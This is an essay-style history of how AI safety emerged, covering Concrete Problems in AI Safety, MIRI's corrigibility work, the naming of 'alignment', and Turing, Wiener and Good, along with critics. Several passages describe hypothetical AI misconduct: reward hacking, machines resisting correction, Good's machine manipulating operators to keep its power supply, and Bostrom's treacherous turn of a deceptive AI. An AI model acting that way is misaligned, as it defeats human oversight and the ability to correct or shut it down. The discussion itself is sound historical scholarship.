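Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016, with more than $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Students there could work on the problem under a leading AI professor and leave with a doctorate in computer science, which neither MIRI nor a short grant could offer.

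"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had appeared that June. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they explained their five problems with a cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: it covers a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- *Scalable oversight*: it has to learn what to throw away although its owner can't check every item.
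- *Safe exploration*: it experiments with mopping, but shouldn't try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: it takes habits from a factory floor into an office, where they are dangerous.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested experiments. To study side effects, a researcher could build a toy environment with a simple task and breakable obstacles, and see whether an agent learned to avoid them without separate instructions about each one. MIRI's work at the time was very different. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved theorems about an idealized agent that acts, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. Readers can check the proofs, but the paper doesn't include a system that a machine learning student could train.

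### Bostrom as founder, or machine learning as the beginning

The view has two versions, which credit different people. The first treats Bostrom as the founder. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of AI regulation in Britain, starts British AI with Turing and earlier researchers but doesn't introduce the risks until Hawking and Bostrom in 2014, when Bostrom "explored these risks in detail". Roytburg and Miller also fit this version, though less clearly, since they name Yudkowsky alongside Bostrom.

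The other version begins with machine learning and treats the philosophers as prehistory. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes "early concerns" about hypothetical systems, prominent from the mid-2000s, but reserves the phrase "foundational work in more contemporary AI safety" for papers like "Concrete Problems". *Studying People to Study AI* dates the field's start to the mid-2010s and describes Bostrom and Yudkowsky as its "intellectual roots".

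Neither of the last two papers dates the early concerns as far back as 2000 or 2001. Citation habits may partly explain this. *Studying People to Study AI* cites a 2008 text by Yudkowsky, probably his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. MIRI's own corrigibility paper also cites that chapter. If academics know Yudkowsky mainly through that book, they will naturally date the start of the subject to a time when Bostrom was already running an institute.

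The machine learning version has much in its favour. Deep learning took off in 2012, and Burden and colleagues credit it with showing researchers what advanced AI might look like, which made experimental work possible. Some of the five problems would very likely have attracted attention without philosophers, since a company selling cleaning robots doesn't want them to break vases.

But the people involved already knew the older circle. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote "Concrete Problems" with four others, were among the early signatories of the 2015 letter. "Concrete Problems" discusses FHI and MIRI as part of a futurist community that had paid little attention to modern machine learning. The group knew the earlier work and chose to do something different, so "prehistory" is too distant a word for that work, some of which was then less than two years old.

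Roytburg and Miller go further and match the five problems to the philosophers' scenarios. They pair negative side effects with the paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. The matches are plausible, but Roytburg and Miller made them nine years later, and the matches don't show where the six authors got each problem. Roytburg and Miller also list alignment among the things that emerged from the 2016 agenda, though at least the word was already in use.

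### Who named "alignment"

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the 2014 paper on corrigibility, which they helped to write, "also introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". They say that they had previously called it the friendly AI problem and that others had called it the control problem.

The paper does not support this. It is about corrigible systems, which let their programmers correct them or switch them off. The version in the AAAI workshop proceedings of January 2015 never uses the phrase "alignment problem". Soares and colleagues use "aligned" twice in passing, once about a system whose interests aren't aligned with its programmers' and once about an ideal system that is "in a deep sense aligned" with their motivations. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the paper's first release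 that October, calls corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The phrase "alignment problem" could have been in the October text and been cut by January, but it would be odd to remove it just as MIRI was adopting it.

Russell has a better claim in the written record. In November 2014 he replied to Lanier on Edge, writing that AI researchers should change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems. FHI quoted the essay on its website and introduced it as a description of its own position.

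Several accounts on LessWrong and related forums connect the two claims. According to people close to MIRI, both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace the term "Friendly AI" in 2014, and neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell suggested "alignment" in conversation, and both began to use it in public. MIRI left out "value" because it saw value learning as only one part of the problem. One of these accounts gives dates from drafts of MIRI's research agenda, which help put the evidence in chronological order.

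| Date | What people wrote |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2014 | MIRI releases the corrigibility paper as "Friendly AI research" |
| 23 October 2014 | Drafts of MIRI's agenda still use "Friendly AI" |
| November 2014, after the 14th | Russell writes of "the value alignment problem" |
| By 20 November 2014 | The drafts use "aligned AI" |
| December 2014 | MIRI publishes the agenda, titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" |
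| January 2015 | *Corrigibility* appears in the AAAI proceedings |

This order fits the forum accounts much better than the claim for the corrigibility paper. But the accounts are recollections from years later, some of them second-hand, and in one rival version, a MIRI employee took the word from Russell's essay rather than from a conversation. Someone who asked Russell at a public event reported that he denied coining the name. He may have been thinking of an earlier use, since Shapiro and Shachter had presented a paper on "value alignment" at AAAI in 2002, though few people cited it. The most likely story is that Russell suggested an existing word, and that MIRI shortened the phrase and applied it to the whole problem.

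The term then spread mainly through MIRI and its readers. Russell switched to "provably beneficial" AI and later to "the control problem", the phrase he had supposedly disliked. By 2018 there was an Alignment Newsletter and an Alignment Forum, and teams at OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the word afterwards.

Russell, MIRI and Christiano did not all mean the same thing by "alignment". Russell meant giving a machine goals that defer to people. MIRI meant whatever technical work would get good results from very powerful systems, including limits on what such a system can do. Christiano meant getting a system to try to do what its user wants. Proving who first used the term would therefore not show which of these problems that person had named.

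Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigibility" in May 2014 in a discussion on Yudkowsky's Facebook page, but nobody infers from this that he discovered the problem. A new name does show that people had begun to need one. The search for a replacement for "Friendly AI" is decent evidence of recognition, because Russell and MIRI wanted a word that people outside MIRI would be willing to use.

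### Who named "AI safety"

Wikipedia credits Yampolskiy with the phrase "AI safety engineering", which he used in the title of a 2011 conference paper. In the paper, he called machine ethics the wrong approach and urged researchers to make machines safe rather than moral. This was a real proposal about what the field should be, but people sometimes cite it as if he had coined the broader term "AI safety".

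Talk of making AI safe is older. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who both later signed the 2015 letter, argued at AAAI that society would reject autonomous software agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. In its 2007 mission statement, the Singularity Institute aimed at "safe" general AI. These examples don't settle who first used the phrase "AI safety", and the words are so ordinary that several people could easily have combined them independently.

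The first use of "AI safety" would also have to be in the right sense. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in a 2022 overview of the discipline, whereas other writers use "AI safety" to cover every kind of harm from AI. Someone who wrote about "AI safety" in medical software in the 1990s would not have been using the term in Bowman's sense.

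*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes how the social standing of the two names has also changed. Its author wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk from AI, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular. More recently a researcher told the same author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. People evidently choose between these names partly for how respectable they sound at the time, so the names are rather poor evidence of intellectual descent.

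### Whether Bostrom only collected other people's ideas

Most of the ideas in *Superintelligence* came from earlier writers, which is the main difficulty with calling Bostrom the founder. Burden and colleagues describe the book as "collating" existing ideas along with many others. The idea of an intelligence explosion was Good's, and the account of the machine's drives was largely Omohundro's. Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length and by name. The term "perverse instantiation" was new, but Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine of 2004 is an example of it.

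Credit for the paperclip example has visibly shifted to Bostrom's later work. In March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list about a mind devoted to manufacturing an endless number of paperclips. Bostrom published his version in an article that year. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) credits the example to Bostrom and cites his publications of 2012 and 2014. It isn't clear who thought of it first, and the two took part in the same discussions. But a scholar looking for a reference will choose an Oxford philosopher's book over an email, and after enough citations the book starts to look like the source.

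Bostrom's defenders can accept all of this. They reply that most AI researchers had not taken up the ideas in the more than ten years they had been available, and that whoever made them acceptable to a discipline did something the inventors had failed to do. Russell's case partly supports them. His own textbook already mentioned Friendly AI, so he must have had access to the ideas. Yet in 2014 he singled out the arguments of "Omohundro, Bostrom and others" as substantial and largely unanswered, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

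According to the same summary, Russell was also concerned because he thought that AI research was accelerating and that senior researchers had become considerably more optimistic about its prospects, which he thought should make them worry more. Burden and colleagues likewise name both the book and deep learning as causes of the growth after 2014, though they say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed". Bostrom published just as AI began to improve quickly, so it is very hard to say how much of the growth would not have happened, or would have happened later, without his book.

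Besides a persuasive book, the ideas also needed a link to existing techniques to become acceptable. In his answer to Edge's 2015 question, Russell connected the problem to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. If it starts out very unsure about human values and averse to risk, it should ask many questions before doing anything drastic. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001 was also supposed to treat its stated goal as a possibly mistaken description, but Russell could attach a similar idea to algorithms his colleagues already knew how to run.

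MIRI was not convinced that this would be enough. Soares and colleagues had concluded that machines uncertain about their goals could still resist correction. A machine told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, for instance, might investigate which drugs satisfy them best and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. This was a technical disagreement between a Berkeley professor and a small nonprofit, and both sides published at venues that other AI researchers read. Advocates of a later starting date have this kind of exchange in mind when they talk about a field.

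Russell kept making the case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An admiring *Book Review* (2020) on the blog Slate Star Codex says he starts with Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars, explains them as cases of machines doing what people say rather than what they want, and turns to superintelligence only when he has to. This approach could reach readers who would have put down a book about paperclips.

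If a field begins when computer scientists accept it, Bostrom shares credit for founding AI safety with Russell, the organizers of the 2015 letter and the paper "Concrete Problems". He has the best individual claim to have made the argument systematic, but other people took most of the steps that turned it into ordinary computer science research.

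## The view that it begins with Turing, Wiener and Good

By 1970, before either Bostrom or Yudkowsky was born, Turing, Wiener and Good had stated many of AI safety's basic worries. Anyone who thinks a field begins when somebody states its problem, regardless of who later works on it, can reasonably start the history with these three.

Histories usually quote only a sentence or two each from Turing, Wiener and Good, and those sentences often sound more like present-day AI safety than the rest of the talks and papers they come from.

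Some histories go back further, to Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" of 1863. Butler described machines as if they were evolving species and called for all of them to be destroyed. That demand is hard to take literally, and *Erewhon* (1872), the novel where he developed the idea, is a satire. Turing and Wiener both cited him, but Wiener also gave the best reason for starting with his own generation. He wrote that the machines of Butler's time only supplied power, whereas those of 1960 had begun to do some of the thinking and communicating.

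### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951 that touch on machines surpassing people. One of them, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), aired on 15 May and was repeated on 3 July. It mainly defends the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. Historians of AI safety are interested in the passage where Turing considers how people would feel if he was right. He said that a machine that can think might think better than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species.

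Turing compared the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity. Nobody worries about that, he said, because people assume it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

The sentence about machines taking control is from the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. He expected opposition from religious people and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, though he thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to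 understand what the machines were saying. Because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he said, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain how this would happen or how to prevent it.

### Whether Turing was joking

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks this passage was partly a joke. In *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018), she describes the press coverage of the first computers, which ranged from wild hopes to fears that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". One newspaper found a pilot model of Turing's computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Proudfoot argues that Turing was mocking both the enthusiasts, when he said that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated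 by another machine, and the alarmists, when he described undying machines that sharpen each other's wits. She reads his reference to *Erewhon* as a sign of irony.

Other scholars also think Turing was at least partly joking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called his 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff". Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of his 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. More recently, Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time", as Ball reports in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*.

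Turing's wording is the main evidence against Proudfoot. She quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of the phrase and his next remark, that it is "certainly something which can give us anxiety". She also treats his comparison with the pig and the rat as ironic. It may be, but Turing used it to make a contrast, and went on to say that the danger from machines was much nearer. The reference to *Erewhon* that supposedly marks the comparison as a joke comes from the other broadcast.

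Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, adds that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, Turing listed objections to the idea of intelligent machines, and the first was people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He thought intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone else, and had more to lose. The 1950 paper includes a similar "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so one had better hope such machines are impossible. Turing probably meant something by the joke, since he repeated it for five years, in a technical report, in a philosophy journal and on the radio.

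In June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no machine could write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. *The Times* asked Turing for a reply. He said he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of human intellect and eventually "compete on equal terms", and then he made the joke about sonnets. The *British Medical Journal* decided that he had probably not meant it too seriously, but a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, took it seriously enough to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.

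Proudfoot and Gonçalves disagree less than they first appear to. In 2015 Proudfoot had acknowledged that Turing's humour had "a serious edge" and that he seemed almost to welcome a humbling lesson for the species. Gonçalves thinks the lesson was for intellectuals who cared more about their power than about independent thought, and that Turing hoped machines would surpass them and help to distribute power more widely. The broadcasts support Gonçalves's claim about the lesson better than his claim about Turing's hopes. Turing plainly enjoyed teasing intellectuals, but beyond saying that machines would have power, he said little about what would happen to it afterwards.

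The evidence suggests that Turing thought a machine takeover was a real possibility. But if Gonçalves is even partly right, Turing also looked forward to some of what AI safety tries to prevent, so he is hardly a better founder for the field if his remarks about takeover were serious than if they were jokes. He ended his 1950 paper with the hope that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

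### Wiener on purposes and speed

Wiener came much closer to explaining what could go wrong. Wikipedia opens its history with a sentence about defiance from an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, had asked him to describe the ultimate machine age and then wanted a rewrite. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Markel then asked for the first draft back to combine the two versions, and Wiener declined. The newspaper never ran the piece. As dusan (2013) recounts in *Norbert Wiener*, an independent scholar found it in MIT's archives in December 2012. Wikipedia's history therefore begins with a text that almost nobody could have read until 2013.

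Much of the essay is about factory work. In the extract that Gizmodo printed, Wiener predicts that machines will lower the value of a routine factory worker until the worker "is not worth hiring at any price", and he fears "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Shortly afterwards, he remarks that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. In context, this reads at least as much like a warning to a society that gives machines its existing economic aims as like a warning to a programmer who has written down the wrong goal, which is how it sounds to a modern reader.

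Wiener later made the argument more fully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which he adapted from a lecture to a committee on science and human welfare at the December 1959 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. He began by disputing the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. People who believed this tended to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener used game-playing programs to show why he thought they were wrong.

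The simplest such program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces lost, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also goes back over earlier games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, IBM's program for checkers (draughts) could beat its programmer, who no longer effectively understood many of the steps it took to reach a move. If a machine like that also works faster than people can follow, they may not find out what it is doing until it is too late to turn it off. Wiener compared people in this position to patients who have healthy muscles but cannot feel where their limbs are, and fall over because they don't know they need to correct their balance.

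His gravest example was a machine that decides when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars of that kind, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. A more ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

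Wiener's best-known sentence comes after these examples and is conditional. If people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". So getting the purpose exactly right matters most where people can no longer correct the machine. This problem doesn't require a superhuman mind, and the bottle factory needs hardly any intelligence. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time. His problem is closer to the cleaning robot of "Concrete Problems" than to the machine in *Superintelligence*.

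Wiener discussed domination in one passage. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He imagined clever Greek slaves who came to run the lives of their duller Roman owners, and he thought that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved. The passage relies on an analogy and lacks the detail of the game-playing argument.

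In the article's last section, Wiener turns from machines to the individual scientist, who works within a process so slow that nobody can see where it leads. He rejects the assumption that the faster people use new powers, the better. His wider subject was the responsibility of scientists. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

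### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. *Arthur Samuel*, an article on his career, credits him with the best work of the 1950s and 1960s on making computers learn from experience.

*Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

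Samuel's reply is a fair answer to the passage about slaves, since Wiener never explained how a machine would come to want power, but it is a weak answer to the rest. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they do exactly what someone specified, and Samuel does not show that what a programmer specifies will match what the programmer wants. His claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in also fits poorly with the fact that his own program played checkers better than he did. The claim can still be true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program's rules, but that includes results the programmer never foresaw, so the claim then offers no reassurance.

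In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the same cliché was becoming less convincing. He pointed out that programs could now play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have. One proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal because the triangle is congruent to its mirror image.

Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he wrote comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's for the mathematician P. R. Masani. He thought Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel (1981) much preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had said that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any will of their own. The contrast is smaller than Samuel made out, because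 Wiener's examples from 1960, the war machine and the bottle factory, also show human stupidity built into a machine. Samuel also suggested that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he expected computers to remain severely limited. If so, Wiener became more worried as computers improved, which doesn't seem paranoid.

The exchange strengthens the case for an early origin. By 1960 two experts had disagreed in a leading journal about whether people could lose control of a learning program, and they had a working program to argue about. Bostrom and Russell usually get credit for creating that kind of debate.

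### Good and the condition about docility

Good returned to the subject several times over more than twenty years. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM research report, described the intelligence explosion six years before he gave it that name. He wrote that the result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Of the early passages, this is perhaps the most similar to later writing on alignment, but it is very short.

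In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By an "explosive" development he meant that science would advance "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

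The tone is cheerful. Good eventually wanted a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built a machine first, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge ("Oracles of the world unite!"). He put the word "motivated" in quotation marks and used it mostly to explain how machines could give useful political advice. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but thought people could solve this by letting it improve itself. Anyone who discounts Turing's prediction because of the jokes has the same reason to be careful with Good's, although Good also wrote, apparently in earnest, that he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling.

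Good's most famous sentence is in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, which some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966. After introducing the intelligence explosion, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often omit this condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before it, while Burden and colleagues quote the whole sentence. The remark about control suits MIRI's own argument, so MIRI had no reason to hide it. Most likely, the FAQ left it out because it was introducing the explosion and only the first part was relevant.

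The condition makes Good's apparent promise that humanity can stop inventing things depend on a problem he had not solved. His wording is also odd, because he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, and a machine willing to do that is already largely under control. In a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* also quotes, he added that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. It isn't clear whether he meant the explosion or the need for docility, but he knew that novelists had already raised it.

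Gizmodo points out that people also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good writes that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*. This omission makes him look more cautious than he was. Like the Yudkowsky of 2000, he wanted superhuman AI quickly for the sake of human survival, although Good attached a condition. Much of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores meanings and memories, because Good thought that building such a machine required a better understanding of the brain or of human thought.

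Good's strongest text for AI safety is his 1970 article "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser (2012) posted on LessWrong, quotes it at length. Good now argued that the chance of an ultraintelligent machine might be small, but that the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He raised the subject mainly so that people would discuss safeguards in time, and he proposed an association for the same purpose.

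Good also took up the idea, which Turing had mentioned in 1951, that people could simply switch the machine off. He thought it was not so simple. The machine could recommend well-paid operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The reasoning behind this comic story is sound. A machine that gives good advice does not need force to protect its power supply, because people who have come to rely on the advice will willingly give up control of the switch. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

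In the same article, Good wrote that if machines replaced humanity and were not conscious, their society would be pointless, with a utility of zero. He gave a negative utility to many past human societies, in which most people had lived in misery, and so thought the machine society preferable to them. Few campaigners against extinction would want to quote this passage. In 1982 he still would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics. He saw that a machine's aims were crucial, but he never settled whether people had to get them right before building it.

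Wiener and Good therefore make a better case together than either does alone. Wiener explained how a machine could faithfully pursue the wrong purpose, but he did not describe an intelligence explosion. Good described one and gave a reason to doubt that an off switch would work, though he said very little about how to give a machine the aim of serving people. Turing adds an early and prominent statement that machines might end up in charge.

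### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser's timeline counts against giving the credit to three people. He posted it on 31 March 2012 as a sequel to his narrative history, and it lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe up to 1993. He left out works that dealt only with whether or when AI would arrive. The timeline also omits Wiener. Muehlhauser concluded from it that the ideas had not appeared all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men" but had grown and changed over many decades as they passed from one person to another.

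The entries support the first half of this conclusion. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that any country with a superhuman machine would have to either restrict the machine's information and get poor advice, or in effect surrender the government to it. Cade expected some country to build one anyway, because it would bring world domination. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but that the machine might instead make humanity redundant. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence but thought people had little choice but to build them, since only a more capable civilization could survive future plagues and asteroids. The second half needs evidence of who had read whom, which a chronological list doesn't provide.

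The timeline can mislead because Muehlhauser described many entries in much later terms. For 1977 he lists Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about a program that spreads from computer to computer and learns to improve its own intelligence. In his summary, the program develops "convergent instrumental subgoals" of staying alive and acquiring resources, and learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret before a "treacherous turn" against humans. Both phrases come from Bostrom, the second from *Superintelligence*, which was still unpublished in 2012.

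In Bostrom's book, the treacherous turn is an argument about testing. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so its makers can learn little about its goals from its good behaviour while it is weak. Ryan's program deceives its makers differently, by faking its own death so that they think it has gone. Calling the plot an example of instrumental convergence exaggerates in a similar way, because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents in general, and a novel can show only how one imaginary program behaved. Ryan's plot resembles the theory, but the general claims are Bostrom's.

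Muehlhauser's cuts have a similar effect on Turing. His entry for 1951 is headed "Potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover" and quotes the prediction that machines will outstrip people and take control. An ellipsis replaces Turing's remark about machines conversing to sharpen their wits, and the quotation stops before the reference to *Erewhon*. Proudfoot bases her reading partly on these two details, so someone who read Turing in the timeline would have little reason to suspect a joke.

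The day after the timeline appeared, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, told Muehlhauser that it might not have been worth the time. He thought most readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake. It also did not seem to him that knowing who first had an idea helped anyone decide what to do now to make the arrival of superhuman AI go well. He asked whether he was missing the point.

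Muehlhauser replied that assistants had done most of the work, and that showing the history could "reduce unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often thinkers reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he hadn't found one. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, suggested a more modest use, letting casual visitors know that such publications went back many decades.

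Muehlhauser's first reason is good, and his own community needed it, given how readers had reacted that same month to his pages about Yudkowsky. His last reason is more doubtful. Someone who reads old texts under the headings of current theory will tend to find the ideas that already have headings. For example, a label like "perverse instantiation" could easily obscure Wiener's point that the exact purpose matters most when people can no longer interfere.

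On 8 April, Wei Dai announced a searchable copy of old posts from the Extropians' mailing list, which Muehlhauser had collected from a website that search engines could not index. The copy covers 1996 to 2003. It omits the list's first five years because subscribers had agreed to keep those early discussions private.

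## The critics' view that it begins with transhumanism, or belongs to safety engineering

Insider histories mention the Extropians, but mostly as the circle in which later writers on AI risk met. Some critics think that transhumanism also gave AI safety its aims. Others would start the history with the engineers who studied how complex technology fails, long before most people had heard of superintelligence. Both accounts are less flattering to Yudkowsky and Bostrom than the insiders' own, because the first associates them with transhumanists and the second gives them only a minor role.

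### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for a transhumanist origin in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass people fairly soon, and cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's essays. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

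Torres said at a public event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as shorthand. The two kept having to repeat that Bostrom was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity and had helped to found longtermism. Torres had been a longtermist for years, so this account comes partly from a former insider.

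Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their abstract, reproduced in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind much of this effort to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve "human stock" by influencing who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies could improve people within one generation.

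In the critics' account, transhumanism connects eugenics to AGI. According to Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, the word dates to 1957 and comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest attempt to create a superior being. They put people who fear AGI in the same movement as people who want to build it quickly. In Torres's view, the two camps imagine much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

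Jaiswal cites writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organizations, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. This evidence is strongest for the years after 1990. For example, Torres points out that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanist aims. Readers can check this in the paper, and the definition matters because AI safety still uses the concept.

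The step from Huxley to the Extropians is weaker. They shared a word and the hope of something better than the present human species, which makes Huxley a precursor but does not show that his eugenics shaped what the Extropians wanted. Torres's *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, dates the movement itself to the early 1990s and gives it two older roots, eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

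Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she came to the project mainly interested in eugenics and was surprised to find the link "direct". Her example was Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote what she called the first book on AGI, in 2007, and wanted to create minds that were no longer human. This is good evidence about Goertzel, who was also the Singularity Institute's director of research for a time, but he is an awkward example for a history of AI safety. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places him among those who consider the existential risk low or nonexistent, although he is president of Humanity+, the largest transhumanist association. Transhumanism may explain why people like him wanted AGI, but not why others came to fear it.

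The abstract also claims that the old eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups. At least some of the harm has a simpler explanation. *What Is AI Safety?* observes that language models produce hate speech because of the text in their training data. Gebru and Torres could answer that developers collect more text than they can inspect because they want a machine that does everything, but commercial competition would also make developers want such a machine.

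### Gleiberman on respectability

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, deals more directly with safety. She argues that transhumanists took up safety to make their project respectable. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarianism and optimism had become a liability for people like Bostrom, who wanted academics and policymakers to listen. Her main evidence that the change was deliberate is a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, another leading transhumanist. He urged the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed.

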